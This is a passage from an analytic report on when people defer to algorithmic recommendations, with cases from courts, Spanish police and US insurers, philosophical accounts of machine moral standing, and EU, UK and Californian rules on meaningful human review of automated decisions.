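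If we take the result at face value, the "good enough" check could explain part of the disagreement with Landes and colleagues. An unexplained recommendation looks reasonable when it is to sell a laptop for more money, but like a malfunction when it violates a moral norm. In interviews, several people who had heard only the AI's answers said the AI must be undertrained. A sentence about minimising harm may have removed that suspicion without anyone examining the argument closely. This explanation fits the finding by Krügel and colleagues less well, because they used a dilemma about sacrificing someone and still found that a justification added nothing.

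Asking people whether they deferred doesn't settle whether they treat recommendations as advice, because they may not know what influenced them. *Robots in the moral loop* describes a field study of robot and human advisers in military dilemmas. One participant called the robot "useful for intel" but did not particularly trust its advice, and none of those it advised said they had followed it blindly. Under the advice-only position, this is how people should think about a recommendation. But Venerina and colleagues recount a 2023 study in which people followed ChatGPT's moral advice while underestimating its effect on them. One of their own participants said the AI had given "something of a hint" and still felt that the decision was entirely their own.

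### Judges, police and insurers

Participants in these experiments had no manager, and nobody's liberty or health depended on their answers. In institutions, staff depart from recommendations at very different rates, and the differences seem to reflect their working conditions as much as their opinion of the software.

American judges often depart from risk scores. Virginia uses a score to identify low-risk drug and property offenders who could receive a sentence other than prison or jail. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) reports that judges gave such sentences to fewer than half of them. Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that judges there changed their practice at first but later drifted back towards their old habits. Judges have tenure and a tradition of independence, so nobody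 can easily make them follow a score, but they do face public pressure. If a judge releases someone who then commits a serious crime, newspapers may blame the judge, but nobody can identify a prisoner who would have stayed out of trouble if released. That pressure encourages judges to override low scores more readily than high ones.

Defendants have had less success resisting scores. Eric Loomis challenged his sentence in Wisconsin partly because the judge had seen a score from COMPAS, whose maker kept the calculation secret. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016 but said a score must not determine a sentence.

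Spanish police depart from their system far less often. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, officers enter her answers to a questionnaire into VioGén, which rates her risk of further violence. The rating determines how much protection the police must provide. Officers can raise it, but they accept it about 95% of the time, according to a 2024 investigation by Satariano and Toll Pifarré in the New York Times. They may agree with most ratings, and they influence the result through the answers they enter, so the 95% doesn't prove that they defer blindly. But raising a rating commits the police to more patrols and checks, which gives officers at a busy station a reason not to do it.

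Satariano and Toll Pifarré report that Stefany González Escarramán went to the police near Seville in 2016 after her husband had beaten her. The VioGén software rated her risk as negligible. She asked a judge for a restraining order, and the judge refused, citing the rating among other reasons. Her husband killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a case against the government for failing to protect her. Her claim to protection did not depend on the software, but the judge used the rating the police already had and so did not assess her danger afresh.

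A judicial review of 98 killings found that VioGén had rated 55 of the victims at negligible or low risk, so a low rating doesn't guarantee safety. The finding doesn't show that officers would have done better without the system, because that depends on how they would have rated the same women and on how many women with low ratings came to no harm.

In American health insurance, the dispute is over whether staff were free to depart from a program's predictions. naviHealth, owned by UnitedHealth Group, used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. They allege that UnitedHealth used the program to override doctors' judgements and cut off care that patients were entitled to. One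 patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, the insurer stopped paying while he still needed care, and his family paid for it until he died.

The complaint also alleges that the company disciplined and fired employees who departed from the program's predictions. Ross and Herman (2023) reported for the health news site STAT, citing internal documents and interviews with former staff, that managers set a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length and later tightened it to 1%. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the reports are accurate, employees with this target could hardly have treated the prediction as one reason among others. UnitedHealth denies that it uses the program to make coverage decisions. It says that the program helps staff tell families and care providers what a patient may need,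 and that decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

The families allege that more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would review the other 9,980. The 90% isn't a reliable measure of the program's error rate, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. It does suggest that appeals usually succeed for the few who manage to file them. Someone recovering from a broken leg at 91 may not be able to appeal, and a family waiting for a decision has to pay for the care or go without.

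In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the families' claims but let them pursue two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The company had promised in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the court could consider whether it had kept that promise. The judge did not decide whether the allegations are true.

### When overriding makes decisions worse

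Staff who depart from a system's recommendations often make worse predictions than the system does. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain a defendant. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and for most of them, the overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and to react less to dramatic recent events.

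In that study, a judge counted as more accurate if, for the same number of releases, fewer of the released defendants were arrested again or missed court. This is hard to measure because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. The researchers therefore compared judges who received similar cases roughly at random, some of whom released many more people than others.

Results may differ in other courts. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly determined whether a judge would see a risk assessment. Seeing it did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and following the algorithm alone would have made them less accurate. Accuracy was again measured by missed hearings and new arrests. So a hospital can't assume from the bail studies that its doctors'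 overrides would mostly be mistakes or mostly be improvements. It would have to compare the recommendations and the overrides with what happened to its own patients.

Overriding a recommendation may be right even when it measurably reduces accuracy. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that Virginia's judges were systematically more lenient towards young defendants than the risk scores recommended. Young people reoffend more often, so this leniency makes a judge look worse at predicting crime. But many people think the young are less to blame, and a judge who agrees has a reason for leniency that reoffending figures can't disprove. Stevenson and Doleac detected no gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment after Virginia adopted the scores. They estimated that strictly following the scores would have reduced imprisonment overall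 but sent more young people to prison.

The same difficulty would arise if Ben's hospital judged its surgeons' overrides by how long their patients lived. A surgeon who distrusted the 0.9 estimate on a hunch and a surgeon who respected Ben's refusal would both appear to have reduced a patient's life expectancy by ten years. The hospital could tell them apart only if it recorded why each overrode the recommendation.

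## Whether deferring to a machine gives it moral standing

A nurse who thinks a patient feels cool may take his temperature, see 39.5°C and treat him for a fever. She trusts the reading over her own impression, yet nobody thinks the thermometer has gained moral standing. A system that recommends moving Ana can seem different because its output is a sentence about what people should do. Whether following the recommendation would raise the system's moral standing depends on which of three meanings the term has.

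An entity can be *owed consideration*, meaning people can wrong it and must take account of its interests for its own sake. It can be *answerable* for its conduct, meaning others may ask it to justify what it did and may blame it. Or it can be *entitled to direct others*, who then have a duty to do as it says.

| | Owed consideration | Answerable | Entitled to direct others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | No | No | No |
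| Newborn infant | Yes | No | No |
| Adult visitor to the ward | Yes | Yes | No |
| Doctor in charge of the ward | Yes | Yes | Yes, over the staff |
| Ethics committee, as a body | No, though its members are | Through its members | Yes, if the hospital gives it that power |

A parent who gets up at 3 a.m. for a crying baby is responding to a need, not obeying an order, and nobody blames the baby for the noise. *Owning Decisions*, a paper on AI decision support, points out that blame is fair only if someone knew what they were doing and had control over it. Philosophers usually call an entity that is owed consideration a *moral patient* and one that is answerable for its actions a *moral agent*, so a baby is a patient but not an agent. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, describes patients as recipients and agents as actors.

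### Coins, arbitrators and delegation

Suppose two patients with identical prospects agree to toss a coin for the only free bed. The loser owes it to the winner, not to the coin, to accept the result, and the winner can complain if she doesn't. Agreeing to the toss doesn't make the coin a judge of who deserves the bed. If someone weighted the coin, the loser's grievance is against that person.

An arbitrator does gain authority when two companies submit a contract dispute to her. She is entitled to direct them, and one of them may have to pay because she says so. But this entitlement comes from their agreement and ends with the dispute, so a wiser arbitrator they did not choose does not have it. The arbitrator they chose also takes on duties, such as hearing both sides, and the companies can hold her to them.

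If the companies instead agreed to accept an AI system's answer, the system would examine the evidence as the arbitrator does, but like the coin, it could not accept the appointment or owe anyone a fair hearing. The agreement would still bind the companies to each other, and a company that refused to pay would wrong the other company. We can explain all of the companies' duties without giving the system any standing. They would, however, need to ask who built the system and for what purpose, which they would hardly need to ask about a fair coin.

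In *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, Radanliev (2026) extends this to organisations that hand decisions to machines. He defines moral agency as the capacity to act intentionally, based on an understanding of norms and on accountability. He argues that AI systems lack this capacity but can exercise authority that people delegate to them, and that responsibility stays with those who design the systems and those who delegate to them. He compares these systems with artificial servants in older stories, such as Talos, the automated guardian of Greek myth, and the Golem of Jewish folklore, a protector whose makers could override it.

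These stories illustrate delegation, but they can't show that machines are incapable of moral agency. That conclusion follows mainly from Radanliev's definition, which he admits is more restrictive than some others. The idea of delegation is useful even without that definition, because people can delegate only the authority they have. If a hospital's director has no right to have Ben operated on against his will, neither does a system acting for the director.

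Even a prior agreement might not bind Ben. If he promised last week to do whatever the system recommended, he could still withdraw his consent on the way to the operating theatre. Nobody else has a claim that he undergo surgery, so he would wrong no one by changing his mind.

### When the person bound never agreed

Ana has not agreed to anything. The two waiting patients could agree to accept the system's ranking, but they can't give away her bed. If she signed an admission form that allowed the hospital to reassign it, the staff could cite the form, though a signature from someone struggling to breathe is weak evidence of consent.

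Many rules bind people who never accepted them. A man whose birth date comes up in a draft lottery didn't agree to the draw. If he has a duty to serve, it is because his government had the authority to conscript people and chose a fair way to do it. If the government lacked that authority, mixing the numbers better wouldn't supply it. Similarly, if Ana's hospital lacks authority over beds, a more accurate system can't give it that authority.

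Because Ana didn't agree to the procedure, the staff do owe her something different. They have to justify both the procedure and its result to her, whereas they can tell the patient who lost the coin toss that she accepted the procedure. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, argues that responsibility involves both the people who act and the people affected, who may demand reasons for decisions made with AI. He assumes that only humans can be responsible agents, so Ana would have to demand those reasons from the staff.

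### Standing that grows out of relationships

So far we have assumed that the coin and the system lack moral standing because of what they are. Two philosophers of technology, Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, reject this way of deciding what has standing. *The Moral Standing of Machines* (Coeckelbergh, 2013) describes the usual method as naming a property that gives moral status, such as the capacity to suffer, and then checking whether an entity has it. Coeckelbergh doubts this method because we can't observe another being's inner states directly, and because we have no book of values in which to look up which property matters.

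Coeckelbergh adds that the standard view can't explain how people behave toward robots. Elderly people who own Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal, stroke and talk to it as they would a pet, although they usually know it is a machine. On the standard view, they must be confused. Coeckelbergh suggests that moral standing develops within relationships, which language, culture and technology shape before anyone asks a philosophical question.

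Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, go further. They argue that people first decide whom to treat as morally significant and afterwards find the properties that seem to justify it. If relationships and ways of talking create moral standing, then deferring to a machine could help give it some. For example, the staff on Ana's ward may be doing this if they consult the system before anything else each morning, call it by a name, and tell relatives "it wants her moved".

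Gunkel and Coeckelbergh use "standing" mainly to mean being owed consideration, which is how their chapter defines it. *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* interprets them the same way but distinguishes their reasoning. Gunkel bases a robot's standing directly on people's encounters with it, while Coeckelbergh bases it indirectly on the value that humans place on it. They also touch on answerability. Coeckelbergh's 2013 paper discusses machines as agents as well as patients, and the 2025 chapter briefly mentions that machines might have social responsibilities. But Coeckelbergh reserved responsibility for humans in his 2019 paper. The editorial *Should Robots Have Standing?* describes an essay in which Dane Leigh Gogoshin argues that actual practice complicates the usual reasons for excluding robots from responsibility.

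Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's 2025 chapter wants mutual recognition to replace domination by one side. That aim counts against the idea that machines could become entitled to direct people, which the chapter doesn't argue for. A ward that obeyed a system without question would have the one-way relationship they oppose. Coeckelbergh also wrote in 2013 that he doubted whether relations with robots would ever make a full ethical demand on us.

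Critics object that how we relate to an entity depends on its properties, as Henrik Skaug Sætra argues in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that properties matter, but only as they appear to us within a social setting. The staff's deference to the system seems to support Sætra's view. They rely on it because it predicts survival well, which they can check, and they would presumably stop if its predictions became no better than guesses. But accuracy is a reason to believe the system, and it has no obvious connection with whether the system is owed moral consideration.

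A more serious difficulty is that, if relationships determine standing, the system might have more of it than the two waiting patients. The staff have worked with the system every day for a year, but the patients are strangers to them. Sætra notes that critics regularly make a similar complaint about traditional care ethics, which is closely related to the relational approach. They say care ethics can't extend rights to strangers.

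Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer the charge of relativism by saying that moral status, once a community establishes it, is a social fact that no individual can change at will. A nurse therefore can't invent her own rules. But if a whole hospital treated patients like Ana as having no claim, that would be a social fact too. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh want to be able to criticise such exclusion, and Gunkel's work suggests a way to do it. Following the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, he thinks meeting another being can demand a response before we know anything about its properties. But if meeting Ana demands a response whatever the hospital's customs are, those customs don't create her standing and determine only whether the staff recognise it.

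### Declaring a machine to be in charge

Coeckelbergh later proposed that statements about moral status help to create it, much as an officiant marries two people by pronouncing them married. *Is moral status done with words?* (2024) replies that individual declarations are likely to fail because they don't fit the conventions of moral discussion. A wedding declaration works because law and custom already give the officiant the power to marry people, which a guest saying the same words would lack. No similar convention lets a hospital director's declaration make a machine capable of being wronged.

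The comparison with weddings works better for the right to direct others, which people do create through shared practices. A referee can send a player off only because the players and the league recognise the referee's role. *The Other Question* (Gunkel, 2019) discusses a European Parliament proposal suggesting that robots might need to count as "electronic persons" in law. A legislature could go further and give a system the legal power to assign hospital beds, as it gives powers to companies and agencies.

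Such a law would give the system an official role without making it able to suffer or answer for its mistakes. Any moral duty to respect that role would depend on the legislature's own authority and how the legislature used it. Obedience alone wouldn't create such a duty. If every shopkeeper on a street pays a gang for protection, the gang still has no right to the money, even though it has power over the street. Staff who always follow a ranking because they are busy or afraid of their manager have not authorised it to direct them, let alone authorised it on Ana's behalf.

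### What a machine would need to be answerable

On some accounts, a machine's moral standing depends on what it can do, whatever people think of it. Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, base moral duties on people's ability to change places. Someone who asks a bank to judge her loan application on its merits must accept that the bank employee could demand the same of her if their roles were reversed. An AI system can't take her place as an applicant. Its reasoning isn't shaped by mortality or insecurity, and it doesn't justify its actions by moral norms as people do. Brand and Nannini conclude that it can't share moral duties with humans.

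Similarly, a doctor who moves Ana could one day be a patient moved under the same rule, but the system could not. Infants can't exchange roles with adults either, yet adults still have duties to them. Brand and Nannini set such cases aside because AI systems replace adults in positions of authority. Their argument is therefore about who can take part in making and answering moral demands, and it leaves open whether a machine could be owed consideration.

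Semler sets a standard for moral agency that machines could in principle meet. She takes a functionalist approach, in which moral agency depends on an entity's capacities, not on what it is made of. She imagines an extraterrestrial, TJ, who speaks English and mixes with humans but whose inner workings nobody understands, and asks whether TJ would stop being a moral agent if its brain turned out to be made of gummy worms. She also argues that moral agency doesn't require phenomenal consciousness, the capacity to have experiences.

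Moral agency first requires intentional action, so if a gust of wind destroys a house, nobody has done wrong. Semler then distinguishes *deontic* moral agents, whose actions can be morally wrong, from *responsible* moral agents, whom others can also properly hold responsible. A young child who deliberately breaks a toy may be a deontic agent but not yet a responsible one. A full moral agent must also be responsive to moral reasons and have moral understanding.

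Semler argues that existing language models and reinforcement-learning systems can't act intentionally because they lack mental states. She reaches this conclusion whether having a mind depends on how best to interpret a system's behaviour or on its internal representations. She also finds that these systems have at most minimal moral competence. The program that ranks Ana can't respond to the promise someone made her, because it has no way to register it. A language model would often change its answer if told of the promise. That looks like responding to a reason, but it may not be, since many models also changed their answers when researchers swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no", which shouldn't affect a moral judgement.

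Semler submitted her thesis in January 2025, and AI systems have improved much since then, so her conclusion about the systems of that time needs checking against newer models. Better answers alone wouldn't overturn it, because a critic would have to show that the improvement reflects mental states or that moral agency doesn't require them.

Newer chatbots do weaken one older argument. In 2021, *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* said that it seemed implausible or strange to demand answers from even the most sophisticated AI systems. People now routinely ask chatbots to explain themselves, and get fluent replies. But explaining a decision is only part of being answerable for it. If a system's explanation for moving Ana turned out to be careless, her family would still look for a person to take the blame, apologise or put things right.

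Semler also argues that delegating a moral decision to an AI system is wrong even when its outputs are reliable, because doing so turns what should be a moral action into mere behaviour. The coin toss for the bed seems to be a counterexample, since it looks fair even though the coin's fall isn't a moral action. One reply is that people made the moral decision before the toss, when they judged the two patients' claims to be equal, and left only the choice between them to chance. A hospital that lets a system decide whether Ana's claim equals the others' has delegated that judgement too. A defender of the hospital could answer that its managers made the judgement when they adopted the system, but this is true only if they knew how it would treat cases like hers.

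A machine that met all of Semler's conditions could be answerable without being conscious. If being owed consideration requires consciousness, as many philosophers think, people could blame that machine but couldn't wrong it. Semler thinks its lack of consciousness would still keep it out of some roles in the moral community. Being answerable also wouldn't entitle it to direct anyone, just as it doesn't entitle the adult visitor to give the staff orders.

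### Why people see moral agency in chatbots

Many users credit chatbots with moral capacities anyway. For *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026), Liew, Tan and colleagues surveyed 758 people in Malaysia, about 94% of them university students. They asked respondents to imagine consulting a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude about personal dilemmas, for instance a conflict between religious belief and a personal choice. Respondents then rated how humanlike, lively, likeable and intelligent such chatbots are, as well as their *agency* (how far they act on their own intentions) and *morality* (how well they can tell right from wrong).

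The table shows how strongly each rating was associated with the other two when the remaining ratings were held constant. A value of 0.33 means people who scored one standard deviation higher on liveliness scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on agency.

| Rating of the chatbot | Link with perceived agency | Direct link with perceived morality |
|---|---|---|
| Lively | 0.33 | Not significant |
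| Humanlike | 0.15 | Not significant |
| Intelligent | Not significant | 0.20 |
| Likeable | Not significant | 0.21 |
| Acts on its own intentions | n/a | 0.28 |

People who found chatbots lively or humanlike tended to see more agency in them, and people who saw more agency tended to rate them as more moral. Chatbots that seemed likeable and intelligent also seemed more moral, but not more agentic. These links were all small. Together, the ratings accounted for 21% of the variation in perceived agency and 31% of the variation in perceived morality.

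Liew and colleagues collected every rating from the same people in one questionnaire, so the results can't show what causes what. Someone who already thinks chatbots give good moral advice may like them more for that reason. Nobody talked to a chatbot during the survey. The team also dropped two of its five questions about humanlikeness, including one on whether chatbots communicate like humans, because they didn't measure it well.

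Even a perfect experiment on these attributions couldn't show whether chatbots are moral agents. A developer can make a chatbot friendlier in an afternoon by changing its instructions. If friendliness raised perceived morality, users would then credit the chatbot with better moral judgement, even though its grasp of right and wrong hadn't changed. A relational philosopher could treat the new attitude as part of the chatbot's social position, but Coeckelbergh himself accepts that some ascriptions of status are better than others. The survey also had no question about whether anyone had a duty to follow a chatbot's advice, and people in the conformity experiments may have followed AI advice without thinking they had such a duty.

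### Power without standing

A machine can gain power without having moral standing. Suppose 50 patients a year object to the ranking in Ana's hospital, and each time the staff reply that the system has decided. The system then in effect controls the beds. It can't answer for any decision, and the staff no longer do, so patients have fewer people who will give them reasons than before the hospital bought the system.

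Brand and Nannini say that a person who approves an opaque system's output without knowing the reasons for it, and can say only that "the AI said so", acts as the system's instrument. This is too harsh on someone who relies on a survival estimate with a good record, but it fits a doctor who approves the transfer itself without knowing why the system recommended it.

The patients lose something too, because opaque systems limit people's ability to contest decisions, as Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026) point out in *The Algorithmic Blind Spot*. One of their examples of a biased system is a recruiting tool that Amazon trained on its past hiring in a male-dominated field and later abandoned. The tool marked down applicants associated with women's colleges. It could harm those women's chances without anyone considering it their moral superior.

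Karthikeyan and Boudourides worry that debates about the moral status of future machines draw attention away from such people and blur who is responsible for harming them. They don't reject those debates, and a philosopher can ask whether a machine could be owed moral consideration while insisting that Ana is owed it now. The danger is more immediate when a hospital talks about its system as if it were a colleague with a will. "It wants her moved" sounds like someone's decision, and may discourage her family from asking who chose to count life-years.

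The distinction between having standing and being treated as having it also applies to Ana. If the staff ignore her objections for long enough, other patients may stop objecting, and people on the ward may come to see complaints as a nuisance. Her position in the hospital would then be lower in practice, but her claim to a hearing would be as strong as when she arrived, and the staff would wrong her each time they refused to hear her.

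## How to mark the line between tool and authority

When staff tell a patient that the system has decided, they are treating it as an authority rather than a tool, however the supplier's contract describes it. Legislators and judges have tried to define that change in terms that courts can apply. Some of their rules depend on what the human reviewer did, others on how the developer built the software or on the reasons the decision-maker wrote down.

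### When a human signature isn't enough

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. A fully automated decision may use health data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

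The EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21, December 2023) made it harder to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve every result with one click. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse in almost all cases. On SCHUFA's reading, the borrower would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA denied having made a decision.

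The law can therefore treat a supplier as making a decision, even if it didn't mean to, because its customers rely so heavily on its output. If the staff at Ana's hospital nearly always followed the ranking, the firm that supplies it might be in the same legal position as SCHUFA. But the judgment concerned contracts, so a court would have to extend it to hospital beds, and the judges didn't say how often customers must follow the output for their reliance to count as strong.

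In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. The new wording would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise between member states then appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

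The member states announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook*. The Society for Computers & Law's summary, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, covers many GDPR amendments but mentions none to Article 22. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations can't start until the European Parliament agrees its own position. The original Article 22 remains in force until negotiations finish.

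The UK inherited Article 22 and replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no *meaningful human involvement*. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how much the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act allows most automated decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets them respond, ask for a human and contest the result, but it keeps tighter limits on the use of health data. It doesn't specify what "meaningful" requires, though ministers may add detail by regulation. On any sensible reading, the reviewer needs the power, information and time to decide differently from the system.

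California's privacy regulator is more specific. Its rules on automated decision-making technology took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses already using the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To stay outside them, a business needs a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The regulator dropped an earlier draft's coverage of technology that substantially facilitated a human decision. A reviewer who studies every score carefully and always agrees would therefore keep a business outside the Californian rules, but under SCHUFA the business might still be drawing strongly on the score. The Californian rules do not cover many hospitals, because they apply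 mainly to for-profit businesses and exempt much medical information.

### Override buttons and independent reasons

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. The Act also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 86 gives people harmed by a decision based on the system's output a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

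These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the EU postponed them in the AI part of the omnibus, which it adopted on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law. The rules will now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas, such as employment and migration, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Mediafax's *UE simplifică normele privind IA de stimulare a inovării*, a Romanian news report on the political agreement.

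The list also includes systems for triaging emergency patients, which might cover the one in Ana's hospital. A program that recommends surgery is more likely to count as a medical device, which is a regulated product. Article 86 applies only to systems on the list, so Ana might gain a right to an explanation that Ben wouldn't. It is doubtful whether she could use it before December 2027. Both may have some rights to information under the GDPR. In a 2025 case about a woman refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract (C-203/22), the EU Court of Justice held that people can demand a clear explanation of the procedure actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough.

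In *State v. Loomis*, the 2016 case about the secret COMPAS risk score, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin held that a judge may not use a risk score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether the offender can be supervised safely in the community. A judge who considers the score must give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and the report containing the score must warn of its limitations, such as its reliance on data about groups. The trial judge had given other reasons, so Loomis lost. But a judge could comply by looking at the score first and finding the independent reasons afterwards.

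To compare the rules, suppose a doctor at Ana's hospital can reject any ranking but approves each one after ten seconds by typing "agree".

| Rule | Has the system crossed the line? |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, read with SCHUFA | Probably, if courts extend the judgment beyond contracts |
| UK Act of 2025 | Probably, because she has the power to disagree but takes no time to consider it |
| California's rules | Yes, if they covered the hospital, because she doesn't analyse the output |
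| AI Act, Article 14 | Not necessarily, because the developer may have built a system that she could have overridden |
| *Loomis*, by analogy | Yes, because she gives no reason apart from the ranking |

The rules work well for identifying a reviewer who does no visible work, but most of these answers would become uncertain if the doctor spent ten minutes on each case and wrote a paragraph of standard wording.

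### Why a person should decide

Someone who cares only about results may wonder why a law should require human involvement. Tasioulas begins *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* with two kinds of doctor from Plato's *Laws*. The slave doctor rushes between patients, explains nothing and prescribes by trial and error. The free doctor investigates the illness with the patient, learns from him, and prescribes nothing until he consents. Tasioulas thinks the slave doctor resembles a machine-learning system trained on vast amounts of data.

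He mainly asks whether AI systems should replace judges. He argues that something would be lost even if the systems applied the law as accurately as judges do. The rule of law respects people's capacity to weigh reasons and act on them, and a decision can fail to respect that capacity because of how it was reached.

People need an explanation that gives the real reasons for a decision, and those reasons must justify it. A program that told wolves from huskies turned out to be relying on snow in the photographs, which didn't justify its answers even though most were correct. A system can also print a good legal argument that may have played no part in producing its decision. Tasioulas calls this a "fool's gold version" of justification. Ana's hospital could easily do this by asking a language model to write a sensitive paragraph about fairness after the life-year totals had already determined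 the ranking.

He also values *answerability*. A human judge can commit herself to a decision and stand behind it, and he suggests that even people who expect to lose may want their day in court for this reason. The designers of an automated system are answerable in a diffuse way to everyone it affects, and none of them decided any particular person's case. Finally, a judge and a defendant who both try to follow the same law treat each other as people who can reason about it. Tasioulas calls this *reciprocity*, and he doesn't think a machine can take part in it.

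The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, by contrast, would accept an AI judge if its written opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions do, regardless of how it worked internally. Cass Sunstein, another legal scholar, cites evidence that human judges can differ widely. In one study of American asylum cases, which courts assigned to judges at random, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. He points out that an algorithm would give the same applicant the same answer on any day. That is true of a fixed scoring program, but less true of language models that change their answers when someone rewords the question.

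The asylum figures are the strongest reply to Tasioulas. An applicant whose judge grants 5% of claims may get a careful explanation and a person to hold responsible, but would still have been far better off with the judge who grants 88%. Tasioulas accepts that better results can outweigh the values he defends, and that people must decide for each use of AI whether they do. He adds that even bad human judging has value because it leaves open the possibility of a real explanation, though that is little comfort to someone facing deportation. Still, a court can become more consistent without replacing its judges. It could use an algorithm to find the judge whose decisions differ so much from her colleagues' and ask her to account for them.

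### Why power needs an explanation

Tasioulas is mostly concerned with the person whose case is being decided. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that the powerful owe explanations primarily to the whole political community. He defines power as one-way control, in which an organisation can shape your prospects and options but you can't do the same to it. Good results don't justify such power unless the organisation also follows fair procedures and has the community's authorisation. Lazar adds a *publicity requirement* that reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out whether the organisation meets all of these conditions.

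Lazar imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables through a secret computer draw and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up someone else's rubbish. She really is a constable, but neither of you can show it. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give her authority over you, because authority depends partly on people being able to know about it. Even if she does have authority and merely lacks a badge, you would have no way to tell her from an impostor, and no reason to obey her that wouldn't apply equally to an impostor.

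Lazar thinks an explanation should do much more than list the factors in a score. It should show which rule the system applied, on what evidence, whether a small change in the data would have reversed the result, and who authorised the decision. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent thousands of people demands to repay welfare benefits. It had averaged their incomes over time without a legal basis, and this became clear only when people found out how the system worked.

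Because the explanation is owed mainly to the community, it can describe the system as a whole. A hospital could publish an excellent account of its bed policy and still tell Ana nothing about her own case. Lazar thinks an unauthorised decision might not even wrong her if the decision itself was justified, although everyone else would have grounds to complain. Article 86 and Feinberg's point about a fair hearing both support giving her an individual answer as well.

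The strongest objection to Lazar is that most patients would prefer a treatment that works better for unknown reasons to a worse one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that we accept unexplained treatments in medicine because researchers can test them in trials, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and both want the same thing. These conditions separate Ben's case from Ana's. The hospital can test the 0.9 figure, and Ben's surgeon wants him to live, so he can reasonably rely on it without knowing how the system produced it. No trial can test the verdict on Ana's bed, and her interests conflict with those of two other patients the hospital wants to save, so she needs an explanation more than Ben does.

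Lazar also considers the worry that people will manipulate a system once they understand it. Doctors who knew exactly how a ranking worked might exaggerate their own patients' symptoms. He answers that the powerful can explain sensitive details to the community's representatives instead of publishing them. A hospital could let an independent inspector examine its formula and give patients the main reasons.

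### Five questions

The five questions below are this report's own synthesis of these laws and arguments, and no court or regulator has adopted them. They apply to how people use a system in a particular place, so the same software could be a tool in one hospital and an authority in another.

| Question | Suggests a tool | Suggests an authority | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the objective? | The hospital chose it openly and can change it | The supplier chose it, or nobody knows who did | Contract, committee minutes, software settings |
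| Can staff depart from the output without penalty? | Yes, if they act in good faith | Departing costs them bonuses, time or their jobs | Performance targets, disciplinary records |
| Who must justify themselves? | Whoever acts against the person's objection | Only staff who depart from the output | The forms staff fill in |
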